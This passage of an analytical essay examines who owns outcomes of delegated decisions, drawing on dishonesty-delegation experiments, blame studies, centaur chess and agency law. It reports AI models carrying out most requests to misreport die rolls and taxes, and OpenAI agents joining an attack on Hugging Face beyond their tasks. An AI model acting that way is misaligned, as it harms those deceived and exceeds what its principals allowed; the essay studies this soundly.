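OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but people sometimes keep an instruction vague because they hope the delegate will do something they would rather not ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving people a small reason to lie and several ways to have a machine lie for them.

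### Leaving the lie to the machine

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group entered the reports themselves. The others handed the job to a simple program and instructed it in one of three ways:

- Some wrote rules, stating which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
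- Some chose examples for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one inflated some of the rolls, and one reported only sixes.
- Some set a goal on a dial with seven positions, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

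| How people reported | Share who were honest | Share if everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| Rules | About 75% | Almost none |
| Examples | About 50% | 33% |
| Goal | About 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. A person who cheats by writing rules has to enter something like "if the roll is 3, report 6", while a person using the dial can ask for more profit without mentioning a false report.

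The last column of the table, which is simple arithmetic, is a reason for caution. Only one of the three example sets and one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a cheat. Among people who used the dial, the share who were honest was about what random choice would produce. I doubt that many people chose at random when their own pay was at stake, but some of the drop from 50% to 15% may be due to the options offered.

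That can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. Vagueness can't explain it either, because a person who writes rules has to spell out the lie. Perhaps it is easier to lie when a program sends the false report.

The dial set a target for the total, between 35 and 60. The program then picked rolls at random and changed them until the total matched. At "maximize profit" the target was 60, which can only be reached by reporting ten sixes, so the participant's objective determined every report. At the settings in between, she determined how much to lie, but which rolls were misreported depended on the program's random picks.

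She asked the program to give up accuracy for money, and any way of doing that involves false reports. A defender of the gap-filling view could correctly say that she never chose to turn the fourth roll from a 1 into a 4, but this is a poor excuse because that choice was much less important than her decision to trade accuracy for money.

Real goals often reveal less about intent. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, tasked with maximizing profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create surge pricing artificially. There are honest ways to make a profit, so the goal alone doesn't show whether the company hoped for a dishonest one. If it did, the company endorsed the trick in advance, even though its instructions never mentioned it.

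### Delegating to people and to machines

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others, the principals, hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents were involved, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals tended to choose the agents who shared the least, which meant they never had to refuse the recipient themselves.

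Köbis and colleagues let principals pick an agent based on its past reports of die rolls. Principals preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

Delegation sometimes makes people more selfish, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them less selfish in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

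Köbis and colleagues tested whether people are more tempted to misuse a machine than a person by asking 390 people to write instructions for both kinds of agent in ordinary language. The writers described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. A second task involved declaring income, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

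Human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best way to stop the models from cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the request. A general reminder about fairness and integrity mostly worked less well, perhaps because the model had to work out what honesty required.

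This supports the tool view, though in an unflattering way. A machine that complies with a request to cheat is still following the principal's direction, so the lie is more clearly the principal's, whereas a human agent who refuses has replaced that direction with her own.

### Who gets punished

A person who delegates a decision may be counting on others to blame them less for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how far delegation protects people from punishment. They gave groups of four students 20 points to divide, with each point worth 3 Swiss francs. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the first two players 9 each and the other two, the receivers, 1 each. The first player could choose a split or pass the decision to the second player, who then had to choose. Afterwards, one of the receivers could spend a point to take up to 7 points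 from the others.

In another version of the game, the first player could instead leave the decision to a computerized die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the outcome was unfair, the average punishments were as follows.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
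| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player avoided about 70% of the punishment by delegating to a person, but only about 36% by delegating to a die. The 36% is relative to the 4.64 points that players in the die version lost when they chose the unfair split themselves.

Players seem to have understood this. When receivers couldn't punish anybody, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. First players who delegated also ended up with more points, averaging 5.93, against 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one.

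Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility, based on how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result. Let $p$ be the probability of an unfair split before anyone acts, and $q$ the probability once the first player has delegated. If $q$ is at least as high as $p$ and the second player then chooses the unfair split, the two players' shares of the responsibility are

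$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

In the experiment, the unfair split occurred in 39% of all groups and in 40% of the groups in which the first player delegated. If the receivers had expected these rates, the first player's share of the two players' combined punishment would have been about 2%, but it was about a quarter. The receivers may have expected different rates, or they may have blamed the first player for not securing the fair split when he could have.

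Under this measure, chance can't be responsible for anything. Someone who makes the unfair result more likely by delegating to a die is fully responsible if it happens. If we treat the depot's scheduling software the same way, the manager is fully responsible for any harm it makes more likely, and the tool view is right about blame. The receivers were more forgiving than the measure implies, even toward people who had left the decision to a die.

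Software that searches looks for the result that serves its user best, which a die does not do. It also differs from the second player, who gained 4 points from the unfair split and could lose points for choosing it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment closer to the case of software. In it, 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a third person's bonus. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people did. The third person could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

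People who delegated to an algorithm that answered wrongly received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group whose own answer was wrong. In the group with human delegates, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may judge a delegator more leniently if a machine fails than if a person does.

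The evidence for this is weak. The difference for machines was barely significant ($p=0.041$), and finding a significant difference in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. People who delegated to the algorithm also received slightly more when it succeeded, €2.70 against €2.38, although that difference wasn't significant. So perhaps the judges slightly preferred people who used the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

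The result for human delegates also looks quite different from Bartling and Fischbacher's, but the judges in this experiment could punish only the delegator, and they were reacting to honest mistakes rather than selfish choices.

### Side effects that people call intentional

These experiments all measure blame through money. Researchers can also test whether people regard a result as someone's own by asking whether that person brought it about intentionally. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) put that question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. They read about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. He starts the programme, and it harms the environment. For half of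 the readers, Knobe replaced "harm" with "help" throughout.

In an experiment by Knobe, 82% of the people who read that a chairman harmed the environment said he did so intentionally, but only 23% of those who read that he helped it said he helped intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did that intentionally.

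Suppose someone warns the depot manager that the new software will split some drivers' days, and she replies that she only cares about the savings. Going by Knobe's results, most people would say she harmed Ana intentionally. If the software instead happened to give drivers shorter days, and she was just as indifferent, most would say she didn't help them intentionally. Her objective and her attitude are the same in both cases. Ordinary judgement seems to make ownership depend on whether the result is good or bad, which neither the tool view nor the gap-filling view does.

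The characters in these stories know of the side effect, so we can't infer from them what people would think of a manager who had never heard of split shifts.

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the characters deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. They got 4.8 for blame when they caused harm and 1.4 for praise when they helped, and people who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggests that the difference in blame and praise may cause the difference in judgements of intention. If he's right, it would be circular to argue that the manager deserves blame because most people think she harmed Ana intentionally, since they may think so because they already blame her.

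Knobe warns that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", since side effects could be unintentional even if people usually call them intentional. The same caution applies to every attitude these experiments measure. The experiments are good evidence of how people assign intention, blame and ownership, which anyone who designs an AI product or a workplace rule needs to know. But the 82% had no information about the chairman's mind that the philosophers lacked, so a majority can't settle what he intended.

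Others have since found the same pattern. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a study by Zucchelli and colleagues in which people gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47. It also reports tests of language models on such stories. Models with only their initial training on text rated the two kinds of side effect similarly, but fine-tuning increased the gap in every model tested. A company that asks an AI model whether an employee meant to cause harm may therefore get an answer with much the same bias as a person's.

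When a robot takes the chairman's place, the results depend on how human-like it is. *You Did That on Purpose!* found the effect for a human and an android, but not for a less human-like humanoid robot. A scheduling program has no face, so people may be less inclined to say that it splits Ana's day on purpose, which could leave the manager as the only candidate for having done so intentionally.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants read about humans, robots and other agents that either knew or didn't know what their actions could cause. They were quite willing to say that a robot knew something if it did in the story. But they blamed a robot less than a human for knowingly causing harm. They even seemed to blame the robot slightly less when the harm happened than when it didn't, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p=0.053$). This may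 be because people look for a human to blame once there is a real victim.

If people are lenient toward both the machine and whoever delegated to it, they may leave some of the blame unassigned. That would be a responsibility gap in people's judgements, whether or not someone is in fact morally responsible.

### Credit and felt ownership

Porsdam Mann and colleagues claimed in 2023 that people who use generative AI get the blame for bad output but not the credit for good output. This treatment is defensible because someone who publishes an AI-written article could have checked it, so the errors are partly her fault. If the article is excellent, it may still have taken her very little skill or effort.

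Knobe's participants gave more blame (4.8) than praise (1.4) even though no AI was involved, so a test of the claim has to compare people who used AI with people who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers give a writer 7 out of 10 for credit when she writes a good article by hand and 8 out of 10 for blame when she writes a bad one. If using AI reduces the credit to 3 and leaves the blame at 8, the claim is right. If it reduces both by 4 points, AI has weakened her connection to the article whether it is good or bad, as the gap-filling view predicts. The tool view predicts no change in either.

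Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment provides a little evidence against the claim, because people who delegated to the algorithm lost no credit when it succeeded. But they were only deciding whose answers to use, and nobody would have mistaken the algorithm's answers for theirs. Delegating probably affects credit more when someone puts her name on the work.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) examines that situation in two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used AI to produce personalized text. They didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the text, but they also didn't publicly declare that an AI had written it. Personalizing the text didn't change this. Having more influence over the text did increase people's sense of ownership, which fits Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's idea that people are more likely to feel they own a result when their contributions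 run throughout it.

Participants who believed that their ghostwriter was a person were more likely to say that the ghostwriter owned the text than participants with an AI ghostwriter were, but both groups gave similar reasons for how they had credited it. So people will sign work that they regard as somebody else's, and they did so before language models existed. The manager's signature on a roster is therefore weak evidence that she regards its contents as her own choices. The studies also suggest that users think some AI text has no owner, since they may disown it without thinking that it belongs to the AI.

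Lima and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, surveyed 432 people who took part in a competition with real prizes, some by making pictures with an AI model and others by judging them. Participants thought that making AI art takes creativity and effort but not skill. They were most likely to attribute authorship and copyright to the people who used the model and the artists whose work it was trained on.

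The tool view accounts for the first group. It explains the second less easily, because those artists had no part in the objective. Their work influenced how the model made the choices that the user left open. People who want to give the artists a share seem to think that at least some of those choices came from somewhere other than the prompt.

Participants also rated the quality, creativity and effort of their own pictures higher than other people did, especially when the ratings determined who won money. Disputes over who made something usually begin when money is at stake, which is also when the people who typed the prompts judge their own contribution least reliably.

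## The record of chess played with engines

People often can't settle who deserves credit for work done with a machine because they disagree about how good the work is. Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who won. People have also played with engines' help for almost thirty years, a practice known as *centaur chess*, so there is a long record of what the humans did and whether it made a difference.

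### León and the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. The players chose their own openings and plans, looked up earlier games in a database, and used an engine to check the moves they were considering. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the León match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove him right, but his explanation is plausible, because being better at calculation should help a player less when both players have engines that calculate better than either of them.

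Freestyle tournaments, which began online in 2005, allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one against opponents who included grandmasters with engines. They used three computers, and their skill lay mostly in deciding which lines the engines should examine more deeply and which engine to trust. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly writes that when the programs gave conflicting advice, the human decided which to follow.

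Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, measured how much such teams gained. Chess ratings predict results, so that a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The researchers took 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments in 2007 and 2008, and 84 games that leading engines of the time had played against each other. A newer engine evaluated every reasonable move in each position, and the researchers estimated ratings from how good the chosen moves were by comparison. Because the engines' games dragged on much longer, they also repeated the analysis without any moves after the 60th.

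| Who played | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Humans with engines, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

By the formula, the human teams would have scored about 67% against the engines of their day using the first column, and about 58% using the second. Some of that advantage may not have come from the humans, because each engine in the comparison ran on a single processor core while the teams often used several computers, and only the best teams reached the finals. By 2013, engines playing alone had almost caught up with the earlier teams. Early results from a new freestyle tournament in 2014 suggested that humans no longer improved the quality of play.

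Human teams that consulted chess engines still played in a different style from the engines alone. Regan and colleagues call a position *forcing* if only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Strong players' moves are easy to predict in such positions, so the researchers used predictability as their measure. By their model, a player rated about 3050 would choose the engine's favourite move 65.0% of the time in the human teams' positions, but only 59.5% of the time in the engines' own. The teams were driving their games toward an early crisis, as people do when they play without computers, although the engines they consulted tended to wait when playing on their own. The goal was to win in both cases, so the difference came from the people.

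### How Jon Edwards won a world championship

In correspondence chess, players send in their moves from home and can spend days on each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines throughout. Jon Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, gives one of the most detailed accounts of what the human player still does in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*.

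Before play began, Edwards studied his opponents' past games for weaknesses. He also gave up openings he had loved for decades, because a slightly inferior choice can lose against a good engine. With White, he looked for positions in which the pawns were locked together and the pieces could manoeuvre behind them for a long time, even if the engine rated the position as exactly equal. He avoided long sequences of exchanges because an opponent's engine could easily find a draw in them.

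Edwards also made his engines examine moves they had rejected. In 2017, against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he wanted to play a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. His engine still rated the move a mistake after days of calculation. But when he entered the next few moves and restarted the analysis from there, the engine found that White could sacrifice the bishop beside Black's king and win by force. Edwards had written a book about that kind of sacrifice, which is probably why he looked for it. He says the engine's role is to test ideas like this one, not to find them.

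Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, works in a similar way. In an interview in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), he describes playing out the engine's suggestions, going back for alternatives, and having it analyze moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He sorts the candidates in a notepad by the type of piece that moves. He doesn't always play the move the engine rates highest. He says that someone who simply copies a powerful engine can reach a fairly decent rating but won't get to the top.

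Edwards's best example of long-term planning is his game in the final against Sergey Osipov, which lasted 119 moves. The pawns were locked, and his engine gave more than ten moves the same evaluation, however long it ran. Edwards decided he could win by forcing Osipov to push one particular pawn three squares, then regrouping his own pieces and breaking through on the other side. He still ran the engine for five days or more on every move, but he says it could neither form nor assess this plan.

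*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, another article by Edwards from 2023, explains what went wrong. It took him 37 moves to force the pawn one square forward. A game can end in a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and he calculated that the next step would take more than fifty. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

The engine's tied evaluations may have been correct if the position was a draw with best play, although Edwards takes them as a sign of the engine's limits. His plan was useful because Osipov might not find the best replies. Edwards learned from the engine which moves were safe, and he chose among them for a reason of his own. He broke the tie himself, whereas at the depot the software chose among three drivers whom the manager's request had left tied.

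In three games from the final, however, Edwards had Black and his opponents chose lines that led fairly directly to equality. In those games, he says, the computer "was permitted to find the draw". Edwards therefore directed some games much more than others with the same machines, and nobody could tell which from the results, since these three were draws too.

### A championship of draws

Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were drawn, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022). The crosstable that Edwards prints shows that a single player lost 13 of the other 17, which makes those games look even less like contests of skill. The remaining sixteen players drew all but 4 of their 120 games against each other.

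Edwards won two games. One was against the player who lost 13, and he attributes one win to a clerical error. He tied with three others on 9 points out of 16 and took the title on a tiebreak, 68.25 to 68. He had worked for more than a decade to qualify, and his earlier wins are better evidence than the title of what he could add to an engine.

Games in the world correspondence chess championship used to be much easier to win. Hans Berliner finished the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. The winner of the 24th, which ended in 2011, won 6 of his 16 games, according to ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. The winner of the 29th, which ended in 2018, won only 3 games, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. Draws are also common in top-level chess without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that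 under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, compared with 75% in the first such match, in 1886. It attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

The 33rd correspondence championship ended in 2025 with ten joint champions. On a computer chess forum, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 draws by late November 2023 and said this was no surprise because 17 copies of the engine Stockfish were playing. A month later there were nine wins, but only because one player had left the tournament. Another forum member explained that this player, three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died on 7 December. Two of the eventual joint champions had drawn their game against each other in 15 moves by shuffling pieces back and forth.

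The draws don't show whether the humans contributed anything. Edwards thinks games end in draws because every top player has put enormous effort into learning to work with engines, and he dismisses the idea that anyone could do as well by running Stockfish on a laptop. But the results would look the same if an engine alone could hold a draw against anybody. One forum member suggested another possibility, that players may often choose moves that Stockfish doesn't recommend but doesn't rate as mistakes. A person could then choose many of the moves without changing any game's result.

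### Whether the human still adds anything

Cowen argues on Marginal Revolution that humans have lost their old job of choosing between chess engines. For years, he says, engines were so strong that having a person choose between them no longer made sense. The choice began to matter again when new engines appeared that worked on quite different principles, but now a program makes it. His example is a system by the researcher Tom Zahavy and his colleagues, which combines up to ten versions of decision-making AI, starting with DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. If one approach gets stuck, the system switches to another. It reportedly played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles that are hard for ordinary engines.

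This shows that software can choose between engines, though not that it chooses better than a person would, because the reported comparison was with AlphaZero alone. Choosing between engines was only part of what Edwards did. He also chose openings for a particular opponent and made the engine search lines it had stopped searching. Both tasks seem possible to automate, but a program that switches between engines doesn't necessarily do either.

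Edwards is less confident about the human role than his championship story might suggest. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he says that he made his earlier discoveries before the newest engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, and that everything has changed since. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in locked positions, which he tried against Osipov. Morrow predicted in 2018 that AlphaZero would never beat him in a centaur game. He may have been right, but by then centaurs were mainly managing to avoid defeat.

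A better test would be a long match between a correspondence champion and an untouched copy of a current engine, with the same hardware and the same number of days per move for both. Most games would probably still be drawn, so the players might have to start from positions where one side is already at some disadvantage.

### How much a few engine moves are worth

People who cheat at chess take an engine's advice on a few moves and play the rest themselves. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much this helps. He set two copies of Stockfish to play at a rating of 1500, the level of a solid club player, and let a full-strength copy replace a few of White's moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 points per game.

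The score depended heavily on when the strong engine stepped in. When it stepped in at random, one move barely changed the score and five raised it only to 0.585. In the better method, the strong engine compared White's prospects after its own move with White's prospects after the weak player's likely move, and stepped in only if the difference was large enough. One intervention then raised the score to 0.66, two to 0.76, three to 0.84 and four to 0.91. By the rating formula, a single well-timed move was worth roughly 100 points and four almost 400.

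Keren didn't test people, who would probably gain less. He found that humans score about 0.08 lower on average than engines from positions that look equally good, because they are more likely to waste an advantage.

The experiment shows why counting decisions is a poor way to measure someone's contribution. In a 40-move game, a cheat who takes four moves from an engine has chosen 90% of the moves herself, yet the engine's four account for nearly all of her advantage over an equal opponent. Conversely, if Edwards had accepted the engine's first choice on every move except the bishop move against Lobanov, he would still have had a good claim to the win. It also matters who chooses when to intervene. In Keren's test, the engine was used to determine when its advice was needed, whereas Edwards himself decided when to question his engine.

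### What the rules count as a player's own move

In chess played across a board, the laws of the international federation FIDE forbid players to use "any notes, sources of information or advice" during play. A move that comes from an engine doesn't count as the player's achievement. Keren recounts that when the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone during a game in 2019, FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

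The ICCF's rules allow engines but state that "players must decide their own moves". A player can consult any program, book or database first, but can consult another person only in team games. Simply accepting the engine's recommendation apparently counts as deciding, since nobody could check, and the win still belongs to the player. Some organizers offer chess both with and without engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America, for example, runs Traditional events, which ban engines, and Advanced events, which allow them.

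The same move can therefore be cheating in one event and win a championship in another, even though the player's goal and the engine's search are identical. This makes it hard to infer credit from the tool view. A cheat supplies the objective just as much as Edwards does, but she doesn't deserve the point, because her opponent agreed to a contest of unaided play. That agreement has nothing to do with who directed the search.

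Even the ban on outside help in ordinary chess mainly restricts when a player can get it. Grandmasters prepare with engines at home, memorize what they find, and play it at the board as their own. Morrow complained to Nastasio that they also take ideas from correspondence games and are credited with inventing brilliant moves that correspondence players have known for years. Ordinary chess rewards remembering moves, so its rules treat a remembered move as the player's own, whoever or whatever found it.

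Chess is a poor guide to delegated work in one important respect, because its objective is complete. Edwards wanted to win, or at least not to lose, and the scoring system already fixed how much each result was worth. He had to decide how much risk to take, and reasoned before the final that one or two wins would probably be enough, but that was still a decision about how to finish first. We can therefore learn a good deal from the record about who chooses the means when a person and an engine share a goal, but very little about what happens when the person has left part of the goal out. The depot manager could easily discover when she reads Ana's hours that she had wanted something else, which doesn't happen to a player who reaches checkmate.

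## What the law of employees, contractors and agents says about delegated choices

Employers, unlike chess players, rarely have a complete objective. A depot manager who tells a new dispatcher to get the deliveries out cheaply leaves most of the dispatcher's job unspecified, and courts have long had to decide when the dispatcher's choices count as the manager's. The old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* means that whoever acts through another acts himself. Taken literally, the maxim is the tool view, but the rules courts apply are more selective.

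### Authority to fill in the details

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Restatements aren't law, but courts often follow them. The *Restatement* defines an *agent* as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent has *actual authority* to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. This includes *implied authority* to do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives.

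Suppose the manager hires a dispatcher, Dilip, instead of buying software, and asks him for the cheapest legal roster. Somebody has to drive at night, so Dilip has implied authority to pick Bashir, and the depot owes Bashir his night pay. If a van breaks down at noon, Dilip can probably rent another van for the afternoon but probably can't buy one.

His authority depends on what he reasonably understands the manager to want, and her exact words are only part of the evidence for that. If he knows that she promised Ana her mornings free, he has no authority to give Ana a morning route, even if that would be cheapest. Specification gaming therefore falls outside an agent's actual authority whenever he can tell that the principal wouldn't want it. In Yudkowsky's example of a mother trapped in a building, a human rescuer who used a gas explosion to throw her clear could not claim that her child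 had authorized the explosion.

But if Dilip had no reason to suspect the promise, he has authority for a roster that the manager would have rejected as soon as she saw it. She can authorize a choice without wanting it or knowing about it. This supports the tool view, but Dilip's authority extends this far only because he is a person who has to interpret her objective sensibly and in her interests.

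A principal can be bound even when the agent lacks actual authority. If the manager privately forbids Dilip to spend more than €200 on a van, and Dilip hires one for €300 from a garage that has always dealt with him, the depot will probably have to pay. This doctrine, called *apparent authority*, protects the garage because it relied on the impression the depot gave. The depot's liability doesn't imply that the manager chose the €300 van.

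The principal can also accept an unauthorized act afterwards. Lawyers call this *ratification*, and it is close to what we have been calling endorsement. Ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize that she didn't know them. Suppose Dilip had no authority to split Ana's day. If the manager approves the roster believing that every shift is unbroken, she hasn't ratified the split. But if she knows that she hasn't checked and signs anyway, a court may decide that she took the risk.

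### Employees, contractors and who pays

Different rules apply when someone gets hurt. An employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the *scope of employment*, which covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes independent conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. The depot is liable if Bashir carelessly hits a cyclist on his night route, but probably not if he hits one after taking the van to the seaside for the weekend.

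An employer can be liable even for an act it banned. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because the driver was doing his job, even if badly, and thought he was acting in the company's interest.

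Suppose the depot instead pays an independent courier firm to deliver its parcels, and the firm chooses the drivers, routes and hours. The depot is generally not liable if one of the firm's drivers carelessly hits a cyclist. It can still be liable, for example, if it was careless in choosing the firm or if the duty is one that the law doesn't let anyone hand over. The main test for distinguishing an employee from a contractor is whether the hirer has the right to control the manner and means of the work, even if she doesn't use it.

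This distinction is a difficulty for anyone who uses employment law to support the tool view. The depot gives its employee and the courier firm the same objective, and both act to fulfil it. If supplying the objective were enough to make the result the depot's own, the depot would be equally liable for both. But it is less responsible for the courier firm, to which it only stated a goal.

A comment in the Restatement explains that a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and can't be an agent in the legal sense, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. So, at least for now, a user who gives an AI agent only a goal is not in the same legal position as the depot hiring a courier firm. There is also a practical reason for the difference, which is that the injured cyclist can sue the courier firm, which probably has insurance, but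 can't sue a program.

Compensation is also a standard reason for making employers pay, and another is to give them an incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose Bashir has a 1% chance of causing a €100,000 accident in a year if he works without rest breaks and a 0.4% chance with them, and that the breaks cost €400. If the depot has to pay for accidents, the breaks save it €600 a year on average, so it will provide them. If only Bashir has to pay, and he has only €5,000, the breaks save him just €30. Making the depot liable therefore prevents accidents, and the calculation would be the same even if the manager had never heard of Bashir.

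Some judges have preferred to base this liability on fairness. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on the dry dock that held it, flooding the dock. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents, but he held it liable because an enterprise can't fairly disclaim accidents that are characteristic of its activities. That reason also doesn't depend on who chose to turn the valves.

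Courts pay much more attention to the principal's own choices when deciding whether to punish her. Under a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* that many American states follow, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if the employer authorized both the act and the manner of doing it, ratified the act, or was reckless in hiring the employee, or if the employee was a manager acting within the scope of the job. Under such a rule, the depot can be liable for the cyclist's hospital bills but not for punitive damages, because nobody in charge approved the way Bashir drove.

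### What fills the gaps in a contract

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Almost all contracts are incomplete, partly because a court can't enforce a term it has no way to check. Courts fill some of the gaps by adding implied terms. Under one traditional English test, a term is implied if both parties would have replied "of course" had a bystander suggested it while they were negotiating.

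Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the comparison between contracts and AI objectives fails when something is left unstated. They consider a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward doesn't cover the vase, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker's contract wouldn't cover the vase either, but she would go around it because she knows that people don't break other people's things and that she would be in trouble if she did.

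They argue that contracts between people work because a large shared structure of law, custom and expectation surrounds them. An AI system with only its written objective has none of this. They suggest research on building systems that can predict, as the worker does, how her community would fill the gap.

Language models can now recognize that they shouldn't break the vase, but they don't always follow the norms they recognize. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognizing that it was outside their tasks. The worker also has a job and a reputation to lose. If an AI agent has no comparable stake, the pressure to fill gaps in its instructions properly has to come through its developer or user, which is another reason to hold one of them liable.

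### Approving what a better-informed searcher proposes

One person can have the right to decide while another effectively makes the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They argue that who has real authority depends on who has the information.

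In their model, a principal and an agent must pick one of several projects or keep things as they are. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick one blindly. The principal studies the options and learns what they are worth with probability $E$, and the agent does so with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. She accepts, because the proposal is better than nothing and she has no way to improve on it. Leaving aside the cost of studying, she can expect

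$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

She has formal authority throughout, but the agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't.

Suppose the best roster is worth €100 a day more to the depot manager than last week's, and Dilip's favourite is worth €80 more. She can always find the best roster by studying the options properly, but this takes €30 worth of her time. If Dilip finds a good roster only half the time, relying on him is worth €40 on average. Studying adds €60, so she should do it. If he always finds one, studying adds only €20, so she does better to sign whatever he proposes.

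The better Dilip is at finding rosters, the less reason she has to check them. She would be right to stop checking, and from then on Dilip would choose every roster and she would only sign it. The same reasoning applies to software that always finds a legal roster, and it explains why Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less over time. Her approval is also weak evidence that she directed the choice, since she would have approved any proposal that seemed better than last week's roster.

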